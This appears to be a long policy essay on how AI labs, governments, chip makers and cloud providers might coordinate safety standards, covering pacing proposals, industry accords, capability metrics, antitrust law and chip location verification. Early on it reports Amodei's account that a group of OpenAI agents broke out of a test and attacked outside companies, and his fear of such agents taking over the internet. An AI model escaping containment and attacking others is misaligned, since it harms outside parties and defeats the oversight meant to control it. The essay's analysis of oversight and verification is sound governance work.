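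The Maloney Act of 1938 let brokers form associations under the SEC's supervision and let members refuse outsiders the discounts they gave one another. Staying out was legal but costly. Congress made membership compulsory only in 1983, long after most firms had joined.

Hassabis's plan also starts as voluntary and becomes mandatory later, but it has no equivalent of the discount. His eventual penalty, exclusion from the American market, would need a government to enforce it. Axios's *Behind the Curtain* recounts that the US government restricted or delayed access to new models twice in the summer of 2026 because of fears about cyberattacks, first with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Such interventions could be the penalty behind a standard, but at present they are a poor one because a lab can't know in advance what would trigger or end one.

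### Pacing the frontier

The employees who signed the July statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing AI development in case it became necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives also signed, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. The statement was therefore partly a message from the labs to Washington, though 267 of the 1,134 signatures are anonymous in the copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026).

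In June, Anthropic had set out its conditions for a slowdown. As Quartz (2026) summarises them, several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in several countries, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped. These conditions come close to giving every lab near the frontier a veto over a slowdown.

By September, Amodei was ready to begin before those conditions existed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for urgency. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in July a group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked outside companies. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet. He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it, without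 halting training.

His plan has three steps, which companies need not take in strict order. First, each frontier lab gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and training as well as its finished models. Labs in democratic countries then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for others, and Huamani reports that OpenAI did too.

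Evaluators inside the labs would help with the problem Fudenberg and Koh identify, that restraint breaks down when companies can hide their progress. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Evaluators invited by a lab can report what they find, but the lab can end the arrangement unless a law or contract prevents it, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

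### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a standards body of their own before Amodei's essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the work was under way. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to open the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

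The planned body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it is expected to set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and to certify outside auditors. The labs had wanted federal oversight but gave up on it when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The government thus became a holdout before any lab outside the group had to decide whether to join. The founders had considered several well-known people for chief executive but had not defined any enforcement powers.

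By early December there was no sign that the authority had opened, but its design matters more than its absence. A body founded by three labs, with no law behind it, can bind only those that join, and its members can leave. The W3C had the same weakness, but browser makers that left it still needed pages to work in one another's browsers. A lab that leaves the authority can go on selling its model as before.

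### Objections to common rules

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposes a common standards body. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that he advised President Trump against it. He argues publicly that each lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely at whatever pace that requires, and that it faces "significant liability" if it fails. Meta would therefore decide for itself when to slow down. It has also refused to sign the EU's code of practice for AI models.

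His argument works only for harm that a court can trace to one lab and that the lab can afford to pay for. It also overlooks competition between labs, since a lab that is able to slow down may still not do so if it expects its rivals to use the time to overtake it. Zuckerberg may believe that the danger is smaller than Amodei thinks, and that slowing down would therefore waste time. No voting rule can settle that factual disagreement.

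Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, opposes new laws or regulations because "the market forces are already there." He says each company should hold a product back until it is confident that the market will like it. Market forces can reduce everyday errors, as in Tsoy's model, but not catastrophic risks that customers can't observe. Nvidia also probably sells more chips when labs train faster.

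Satya Nadella of Microsoft supports "deliberate pacing" and likes the idea of evaluators inside the labs, but he wrote that the effort "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities" and should represent other companies, countries and academic fields. Of the three executives' objections, his is the easiest for the founders to meet. They could give seats and votes to outsiders, as Hassabis's version of the board would have done. If they did and Microsoft still stayed away, it would be reasonable to look for a commercial motive.

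Other critics fear that the largest labs will use safety rules to entrench themselves. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a certification process, while Axios points out that start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Hassabis's exemption for weaker models protects a start-up only until its model can compete with those of the board's members. The start-up then has to submit the model to a body that its competitors pay for. A fixed limit on the length of a review, tests written by outsiders, and appeals to someone other than the founders would reduce the danger. The WHATWG is a bad model for appeals, because the last appeal there goes to the browser companies themselves.

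Others object that self-regulation asks too little. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, who thinks that only legal liability, regulation and a change in "the race dynamics" can reduce the risks. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) favours independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator that the White House controls. The two positions can be combined, since an independent body that writes a good standard may still need a law to make anyone follow it.

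### The accord of 29 September

Zuckerberg then helped produce an alternative. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), the idea came from his conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for the Chinese president. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Huang gathered support for it. On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it at the White House with Trump, as did Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

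The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long. Each company promises to introduce "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to check that they work and give the auditor's reports to a board committee. The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time, but it has no penalties and originally had no dates. Trump called it "morally binding". Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to.

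The accord fits Zuckerberg's view that each lab should look after its own safety, because it requires only controls internal to each company. Labs that wanted more could sign too, since it did not stop them from building their own authority. In Tsebelis's terms, the accord lies in the winset of the six signatories, meaning that all of them preferred it to having no agreement. Anything stronger would probably have lost Meta or Nvidia. The sequence resembles the banks' response to TLS 1.3, when companies that disliked one body's standard obtained a milder one elsewhere, except that here the people who wanted the stricter standard also signed the milder one.

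Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others signed, but Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Nadella's published complaint does not explain this, because the accord gives no company control over another. Both companies train their own models and rent computing power to other labs, so they may have been unsure which promises would apply to them. Or they may simply have needed more time, in which case they would sign once they had a deadline.

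The dates came on 3 December, after the six companies met with the administration's AI task force. Its chair, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and once ran the SEC, which oversees FINRA. According to the White House wording in the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to form an internal team by 31 December, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" and announce how it will introduce technical controls, including some to stop models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and a committee of independent directors will "aim to" meet to review compliance.

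Deadlines help to distinguish a slow company from an unwilling one, but the labs' deadlines mostly cover the start of the work. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The January standards are also internal, so six companies could meet the deadline with six different sets of standards. Auditors could then confirm that each lab follows its own rules, but no one could say which lab is safer. The authority's plan to certify auditors and write common tests would fill that gap if Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX accepted its work.

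### What to measure

A limit on the pace of AI needs a unit of measurement. On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a lab show adequate safeguards before it passes each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

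A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. To calculate perplexity, testers take the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that the model gave to the n tokens that did come next in a sample of text:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

If a sample has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing each time among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1, so a limit on ability would appear as a minimum perplexity. The measure takes little computation and gives a single number. It also allows some comparison with people, because in 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured how well they could guess the next letter of a text.

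Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity leaves out much of what makes models capable. Labs also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it much better at writing software without making it any better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity would push labs to do more reinforcement learning. Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, for example by training a model to predict slightly worse on the kind of text that the testers use.

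Kaplan's objections are technical and others can check them, which is what ISO asks of a country that votes against a draft. They may also have commercial consequences. OpenAI's limit would hurt a lab that is strong in predicting text more than one that is strong in reinforcement learning, and a limit based on finished tasks would do the opposite. Simcoe's study of the IETF suggests that such stakes prolong an argument even when both sides want an agreement.

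The disagreement could end with several measures instead of one. Hassabis's plan already relies on a group of benchmarks that the standards body would revise, perhaps every quarter. If labs had to stop and show their safeguards on reaching any one of several limits, a lab that avoided the limit on perplexity might still reach the one on software tasks. More limits would also mean more arguments about where to set them. A neutral tester could help with those, and the UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), offers its expertise for technical standards but says it does not wish to impose them.

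### Antitrust limits

American competition law may forbid the labs to agree on such limits by themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a bare agreement between competitors to restrict output, without weighing its benefits. A promise among rivals to release weaker models, or to delay releases, could look like such an agreement. A safety motive might not make it lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public.

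Courts are more lenient towards standards for testing or auditing, and weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. The danger is that rivals use the process to exclude a competitor. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited 230 people to join a standards association and vote against plastic conduit. The proposal to allow it lost by 394 votes to 390, and the Supreme Court refused to protect the steel company Allied Tube from an antitrust claim. Labs would invite a similar suit if they wrote a test that only open-weight models failed and had no good technical reason for it.

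Government supervision can protect an industry body's rules from antitrust law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the SEC's power over brokers' commission rates protected the exchange's fixed rates. Without federal oversight, the Standards Authority lacks both FINRA's legal protection and its compulsory membership. Congress could grant an exemption. The Defense Production Act also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives those who follow them a defence against antitrust claims. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need the government's support.

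A lab may still decide on its own to slow down, as Altman said in September that OpenAI was doing, but it takes a legal risk if it agrees with a competitor that both will slow down.

### Which labs could block which standard

Whether a lab is indispensable depends on the standard. A lab is indispensable to an audit standard if audits of the other labs would not be worth having without it. It is indispensable to a release-testing standard if someone could use its untested model to do the harm that the tests are meant to prevent, and to a pacing standard if it could overtake the labs that slow down.

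| Party | Audit standard | Release testing | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Nearly indispensable | Indispensable | Indispensable |
| SpaceX and Meta | Dispensable | Indispensable once their models are dangerous enough | Indispensable unless the slowdown is short |
| Microsoft and Amazon, as developers | Dispensable | Dispensable for now | Dispensable for now |
| Chinese labs | Dispensable | Indispensable against misuse | Indispensable unless the slowdown is short |
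| Open-weight developers | Dispensable | Indispensable against misuse | Depends on how far behind they are |

An audit of OpenAI improves OpenAI's controls whether or not Meta is audited, so no single lab can defeat an audit standard by refusing it. A refusal by a lab with the most capable models would do the most damage, though, much as a large transit network matters more to routing security than a small one. Meta and SpaceX have agreed to audits under the accord, so the remaining problem is what those audits contain. Auditors may matter more than labs here, because few organisations can judge how a frontier lab trains its models. If METR and a handful of others declined to endorse a superficial audit, the labs would have to improve it or hire a less able auditor. A common list of certified auditors would make the second option harder.

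Release testing follows the weakest-link rule when the danger is deliberate misuse, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all indispensable now. SpaceX and Meta will become indispensable when their models reach the same level of danger, as would Microsoft and Amazon if theirs did. A customer or regulator could get around an American lab's refusal by declining to buy its untested models or allow them on the market, as Hassabis's mandatory stage would do.

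That remedy does little against an open-weight developer. The rule could stop American companies from selling services based on a model, but a criminal would download a copy. The standards body could also test the model without permission once the weights are public, but by then the developer could not withdraw them. The developer also has more to lose from a failed test. A lab that keeps its weights private can add a filter and try again, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so its developer might have to retrain it or not publish it.

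Commercial and political arguments over open weights were already under way in July. Willison (2026) describes a letter defending open-weight models that Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic replied that it had never advocated banning such models, but called for action against large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An open-weight developer might well see a strict release test as effectively a ban. Testers could reduce that suspicion by publishing the pass mark in advance and applying it to closed models with their safeguards removed.

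Pacing gives the holdouts the most power, because labs that slow down while others continue at full speed can never gain more time than the lead they started with. Suppose a group of labs is six months ahead of everyone else and slows to half its normal speed. The gap closes by half a month every month, so the others catch up after a year. In that year the leaders make six months' progress instead of twelve, which gives them six extra months to work on safety. If they slow to three-quarters of their normal speed, the others need two years to catch up, but the gain is still six months.

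Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Any lab less than a year behind the leader is indispensable to a one-year delay, and any lab less than two years behind is indispensable to a two-year delay. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are close enough together that any one of them could block almost any slowdown, though all three favour slowing down, as does Musk. Meta is the American lab whose refusal matters most, because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects coordination and it has the money to catch up. If the government does not step in, the other labs might offer to slow down only if Meta does too, with evaluators in every lab to confirm it. This would test whether Zuckerberg objects to the pace or to the coordination. Even making the offer would be risky under antitrust law without official approval.

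Microsoft and Amazon are further behind as developers, and Nadella's support for pacing makes Microsoft an unlikely holdout. Both companies have more influence through their data centres.

Chinese labs are the hardest to bring under common safety standards. Their best models trail the American ones by months. The gap had already narrowed in July, when *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) covered both the surprise at Moonshot's Kimi K3 and the growing support for Hassabis's plan. No American standards body can make these labs join, and they have a motive to refuse, because a lab that is behind gains ground whenever the leaders slow down.

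But the followers' speed depends partly on the leaders', which this arithmetic leaves out. A lab that learns from its rivals' published methods, or distils their models, has less to learn from if they slow down. If the leaders' half speed reduced the followers to 80 per cent of theirs, the followers would take 20 months to close the six-month gap, and the leaders would gain ten months of extra time instead of six. Preventing distillation, or anything else that slowed the followers, such as a shortage of chips, would lengthen the lead further without any Chinese lab's consent.

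## Chip makers and standards for verifying AI hardware

American export controls slow Chinese labs only if they keep chips out of China, and smugglers have found ways around them. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that in March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes location verification, a technical check on where a chip is operating, as a key proposal for enforcing the controls. An agreement to slow AI development would require more information than a chip's location, such as what software it runs and how much training it has done.

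Chips can do these things only if their makers build the functions into the hardware or its firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. Chip makers are therefore the implementers, as browser makers were for web standards.

### What a chip can prove

The other verification methods depend on secure boot. When the chip starts, a small program fixed in the silicon checks that the maker has signed the firmware, and loads it only if so. Without that check, an owner could install altered firmware that falsified the results of every later check.

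*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) defines attestation as the process by which a modern AI chip verifies its identity with a unique cryptographic key embedded in it. The chip can also sign a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code. A regulator far away can compare this fingerprint with that of the approved software. Some of the hardware this requires already exists. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Nvidia's H100 chips contain trusted execution environments, which are protected areas that the rest of the computer cannot read or change.

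Recording a large training run is harder. Suppose a standard required labs to report any run of more than 10²⁶ operations. If 10,000 chips each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, they reach that total in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Each chip's counter would then show only 10²², so a verifier has to add up the counters and know that none is missing. One proposal, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a second processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors every instruction and data transfer and avoids counting the same work twice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that this processor would be a single point of failure.

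### Measuring distance with a timed reply

A location check combines attestation with timing. As *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains, a server at a known place, called a landmark, opens an encrypted connection to the chip and sends it a challenge, such as a random number, so the chip cannot prepare its answer in advance. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and sends it back. The server checks the signature to confirm that the right chip replied, and measures how long the reply took.

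Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The message has to go there and back, so a reply that arrives after *t* milliseconds came from at most 100 × *t* kilometres away. If a smuggler might use radio links, which are faster than fibre, the safe limit is 150 × *t* kilometres.

Suppose an exporter has permission to send chips to a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from one of them in 4 milliseconds. The chip is within 400 kilometres of the server if the signal travelled by fibre, and within 600 kilometres however it travelled. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds by fibre, or a little over 13 by the fastest possible route. If the server accepted only replies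 faster than 13 milliseconds, it would reject every chip in Hainan.

A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one, because any chip can wait before answering. Several landmarks can narrow the estimate, but only a fast reply gives a maximum distance that the chip's owner cannot fake. Regulators therefore need a landmark reasonably close to every approved site.

### How the check fails

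A smuggler could leave an ordinary computer at the approved address in Johor and send the AI chip to Hainan. The computer would forward each challenge over fibre and return the chip's genuine signature, so the regulator could detect the move only from the delay. If congestion sometimes slows replies from chips still in Johor to 25 milliseconds, and the regulator sets the limit at 25 to avoid false alarms, the chip in Hainan passes because its relayed reply takes 20. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply removes random delays, but not the constant ones that the server's own software adds.

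Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, try to remove that slack by putting a 5G radio inside the chip's package, so that replies do not pass through the owner's computer. In their analysis, a checking station could be up to 1,410 kilometres from the chip and still catch a relay from 3,000 kilometres away, compared with at most 619 kilometres for an earlier design, so each station could cover about five times the area. They also found that with ordinary 5G, no station would be close enough to catch such a relay.

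Stealing the key defeats the method. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls key theft the main security issue, because anyone who extracts a chip's private key can make another device pose as that chip. The smuggler could then leave that device in Johor and use the real chip anywhere.

The location check also cannot always establish which country a chip is in. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a check that places a chip within 400 kilometres of Hanoi cannot rule out that it is in China. Chips in transit or in a warehouse have no power and cannot respond. A chip that stops responding might be broken, switched off or stolen, so the regulator still has to send someone to inspect it. The check cannot show who is using the chip either, since a Chinese company can rent one in Malaysia over the internet. Only checks on cloud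 customers would detect this.

### Two governments and one feature

Nvidia's public objections began with an accusation from China. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over the H20, a chip it sold in China. Fortune (2025) reports that the regulator demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks" about two weeks after the Trump administration had lifted its block on the chip. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an account in which the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control.

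NVIDIA then argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips did not and should not have such features. It noted that the same family of processors is found in hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, the company published the post in English and Chinese and urged American policymakers to drop proposals for tracking or disabling chips, which it called a "gift to hackers and hostile actors".

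The security argument against remote shutdown is strong. If one credential could disable every chip of a given type, an attacker who stole it could stop hospitals and factories in many countries at once. A timed signature does not let the server disable chips. The chip only responds to a request, using a key it already has, and the response reveals its region but not its address. Some risk remains, because new code may have flaws and a foreign intelligence service would be interested in a list of where a country's AI chips are.

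CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from an advocacy group that supports mandatory checks, replies that the American bill does not require a kill switch or geofencing, which would make a chip stop working outside an approved area. That answers Nvidia's worst case but also weakens the standard. Under the 5G design, a chip must keep renewing a short-lived permission to run, so a smuggled chip would soon stop working. If a check only reports location, a smuggler can ignore it and keep using the chip. However, a mechanism with more power over smuggled chips could also do more harm to honest owners if someone else took control of it.

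China would object even to a perfectly secure design, because its regulator has reason to oppose any feature that helps Washington enforce export controls. Nvidia risks sales in China by agreeing to such a feature. In its blog post, Nvidia was therefore defending itself to two governments that wanted opposite things, which makes it hard to know how much security concerns motivated its position. Nvidia may have believed its security argument even though the argument also protected its revenue.

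### Location software from Nvidia

Nvidia has since built much of the technology it said should not be mandatory. In December 2025 it announced data-centre management software that it described as opt-in. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) reports that the software could show where a customer's chips were and had no kill switch. A rudimentary location check based on signal delay had already worked on H100 chips, and Nvidia confirmed that it was developing one on the same principle, with its own servers as reference points. The service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available at no charge in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

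On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Customers would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses server data and communication delays.

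Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, out of the millions that Nvidia has sold. An optional tool mostly covers honest customers, because a smuggler will not install it. Making it compulsory for neoclouds solves this problem if Nvidia is willing to withhold chips or support from customers that refuse. But Nvidia still chooses which customers the rule covers and decides what counts as a failure.

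The announcement also weakens the claim that location checks are impractical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) describes an interview that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, gave to MIT Technology Review. Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had answered the technical question with "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account alone would be weak evidence, but the company's own product supports it.

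### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act has become less strict as its chances of passing have improved. The May 2025 draft (U.S. House, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location verification in advanced chips. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 allowed a year and a wider choice of methods. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the committee acted a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed that the Secretary first assess which mechanisms could work.

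In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who wants a stricter law, points out that the March version accepts periodic on-site audits as an alternative to timed signals. Rehman wants the visits to be random or at very short notice, because a predictable date gives the owner time to move incriminating equipment. The Secretary could still require this, because the bill sets deadlines and leaves the choice of method to the department.

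Both the 2025 and the March 2026 versions of the bill call for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect. This phrase gives chip makers some influence even after they lose the vote, since they know more than the department about what their chips can do. A company that wanted to delay the rule could say that a workable method isn't ready. Nvidia will find this harder now that it requires some of its customers to use Fleet Intelligence.

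In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that removed a related measure, the Gain AI Act, from the annual defence bill. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills 2026) reports that both companies were lobbying again in September 2026 to remove or soften the chip provisions of the next one. By then *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, had reported that the Senate's version would include the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and the Match Act covers chipmaking equipment.

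On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the three bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, which made him a veto player in Tsebelis's sense. The same day, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether his company had complied with export law. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the text of the defence bill came out on 8 December and that the House could vote that week. The bill included all three measures, and The Business Times expected Congress to pass them within days (*New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*,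 2026).

### Who would have to agree

Nvidia sells far more AI chips than AMD, its nearest rival on the open market, while Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres. Market shares depend on whether one measures revenue, chips or computing power, and on whether one includes the chips that Google and Amazon keep. The following shares of the world's AI computing power are invented for illustration: Nvidia 65 per cent, Google 15, Chinese makers 9, Amazon 6 and AMD 5. If a limit on training runs needs to cover 90 per cent of that computing power, Nvidia and Google can each block it alone. Any two of the other three can also block it together, because even the smallest pair, Amazon and AMD, has 11 per cent.

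Location checks on exported chips need less coverage because they reduce smuggling of each type of chip that has them. If AMD refused to adopt them, Nvidia's checks would still help, but smugglers would turn to AMD's chips, and there are enough of those to matter. Google and Amazon have less to hide from such checks because they know where their own data centres are.

Nearly all of these designers depend on one manufacturer, TSMC, which depends on ASML for its most advanced machines. TSMC is therefore indispensable to the supply of chips, but not to every standard for them. It has no part in a check that runs as software on finished chips, but a design with a radio in the chip's package would need cooperation from TSMC or another packaging company. ASML could not add a location check to a chip, but the limits on where it may sell its machines affect how many advanced chips Chinese companies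 can make.

| Party | Location checks on exported chips | Proof of the software a chip runs | Limits on large training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Indispensable unless inspections are enough | Indispensable for its own chips | Indispensable |
| AMD | Dispensable at first, but a way out for smugglers | Indispensable for its own chips | Depends on the coverage needed |
| Google and Amazon | Mostly unaffected | Indispensable for models trained on their chips | Google indispensable, Amazon probably |
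| TSMC | Needed only for new hardware | Needed only for new hardware | Needed if the counter is in the chip |
| ASML | Dispensable | Dispensable | Dispensable |
| Chinese makers | Unaffected | Outside American rules | Indispensable to a worldwide limit |

Chinese chip makers such as Huawei have no part in a scheme to keep American chips out of China. But if a treaty limited AI training in every country, their chips would need counters that other governments trusted. Neither Nvidia nor Congress can make that happen, and an American standard could make it harder by convincing Beijing that any such mechanism is an American tool.

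### Inspections, buyers and export licences

There are ways to check where chips are without Nvidia's consent. BIS could inspect data centres, and Nvidia says it already checks some chips at customers' sites after delivery. But inspections need staff and travel, and each one only shows where the chips are on that day. An outside company could instead build a FlexHEG device to sit beside the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that this would take two to three years: one to two for development and another for mass production and fitting the device to existing chips. Nvidia could make the work much harder by refusing to share details of its interfaces. Crude location checks might work without Nvidia's help, but Nvidia can change its firmware and is best placed to confirm that a given key belongs to a genuine chip. Under the test of cost and time,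 Nvidia is close to indispensable to a good location standard for the next few years.

Market access is a better offer to Nvidia than a cash payment of the kind that won over ASML, because Nvidia gives its location software away and worries about sales. The CAIS Action Fund argues that without verification BIS must either restrict exports broadly, which drives buyers to Chinese chips, or approve them and accept smuggling. If regulators could see where chips were, they might let Nvidia sell more of them in Malaysia or Indonesia. Some companies have supported the bill on those grounds. Nvidia has to weigh those sales against the ones it might lose in China, though a ban on its Blackwell chips there would leave it with fewer sales to lose.

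Large buyers could do more to promote attestation. A lab that rents computing power wants proof that nobody has altered the machine holding its model, and a cloud company with many such customers could refuse to buy chips that cannot provide it. Chip makers would then have to comply, much as certificate issuers did when Apple's devices began rejecting long-lived certificates. Buyers have less reason to insist on location checks, because honest buyers already know where their chips are and buyers who smuggle chips would not want them located.

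A condition on export licences is the best fit for location verification. A company that refused would lose the sale, and because the rule would apply to both Nvidia and AMD, neither would lose customers to the other by complying. Nvidia would also avoid having to choose publicly between the American and Chinese governments, because it could tell Chinese regulators that the law required it to comply. The regulators might punish it anyway, and customers in other countries may not want chips that report to an American agency.

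Export licences give Washington no control over chips that stay in the United States, where the leading American labs do much of their training. A standard for recording large training runs there would need a separate law or a condition imposed by cloud companies. Huang, who opposes new AI laws but signed the September accord, would have less to lose from such a rule than from an export ban, unless the rule made labs want to buy fewer chips.

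## Cloud providers and standards for who may use large-scale computing

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's AI computing power. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. These cloud providers could apply a safety standard to their customers without waiting for anyone to redesign a chip.

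### What a cloud provider can see and stop

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, examined the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them. Every provider knows a customer's name, billing address, payment details and the IP addresses it connects from. A customer can falsify much of this, but it can hardly falsify how many chips it rented or for how long, because the provider allocates the chips and bills for them.

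Providers also monitor power use and traffic between machines, mainly to find faults, but these measurements give clues about the job being run. Training a large model keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with heavy traffic among them and little to the internet. Researchers have built classifiers that identify the kind of AI model from such data with 95 per cent accuracy, but mostly on jobs they ran themselves. Even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high, since a provider that checked 200 legitimate jobs would wrongly flag about ten.

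A provider does not normally see a customer's code, training data or finished model, so it cannot tell whether a lab tested the model for dangerous abilities. Protected areas inside newer chips might let a customer prove such a fact while keeping the rest secret, but in 2024 these methods were still unproven in commercial use. The provider can close an account whenever it likes, but it cannot stop one dangerous model while leaving the customer's other work running.

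### Four candidate standards

Banks have to identify their customers and, in risky cases, find out who ultimately owns them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed similar duties for companies that rent out computing power. The checks would apply only to customers above a certain level of use, who are few enough that a provider could investigate each one properly.

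A second standard would make providers report very large training runs to a regulator. This mostly uses billing records that they already keep.

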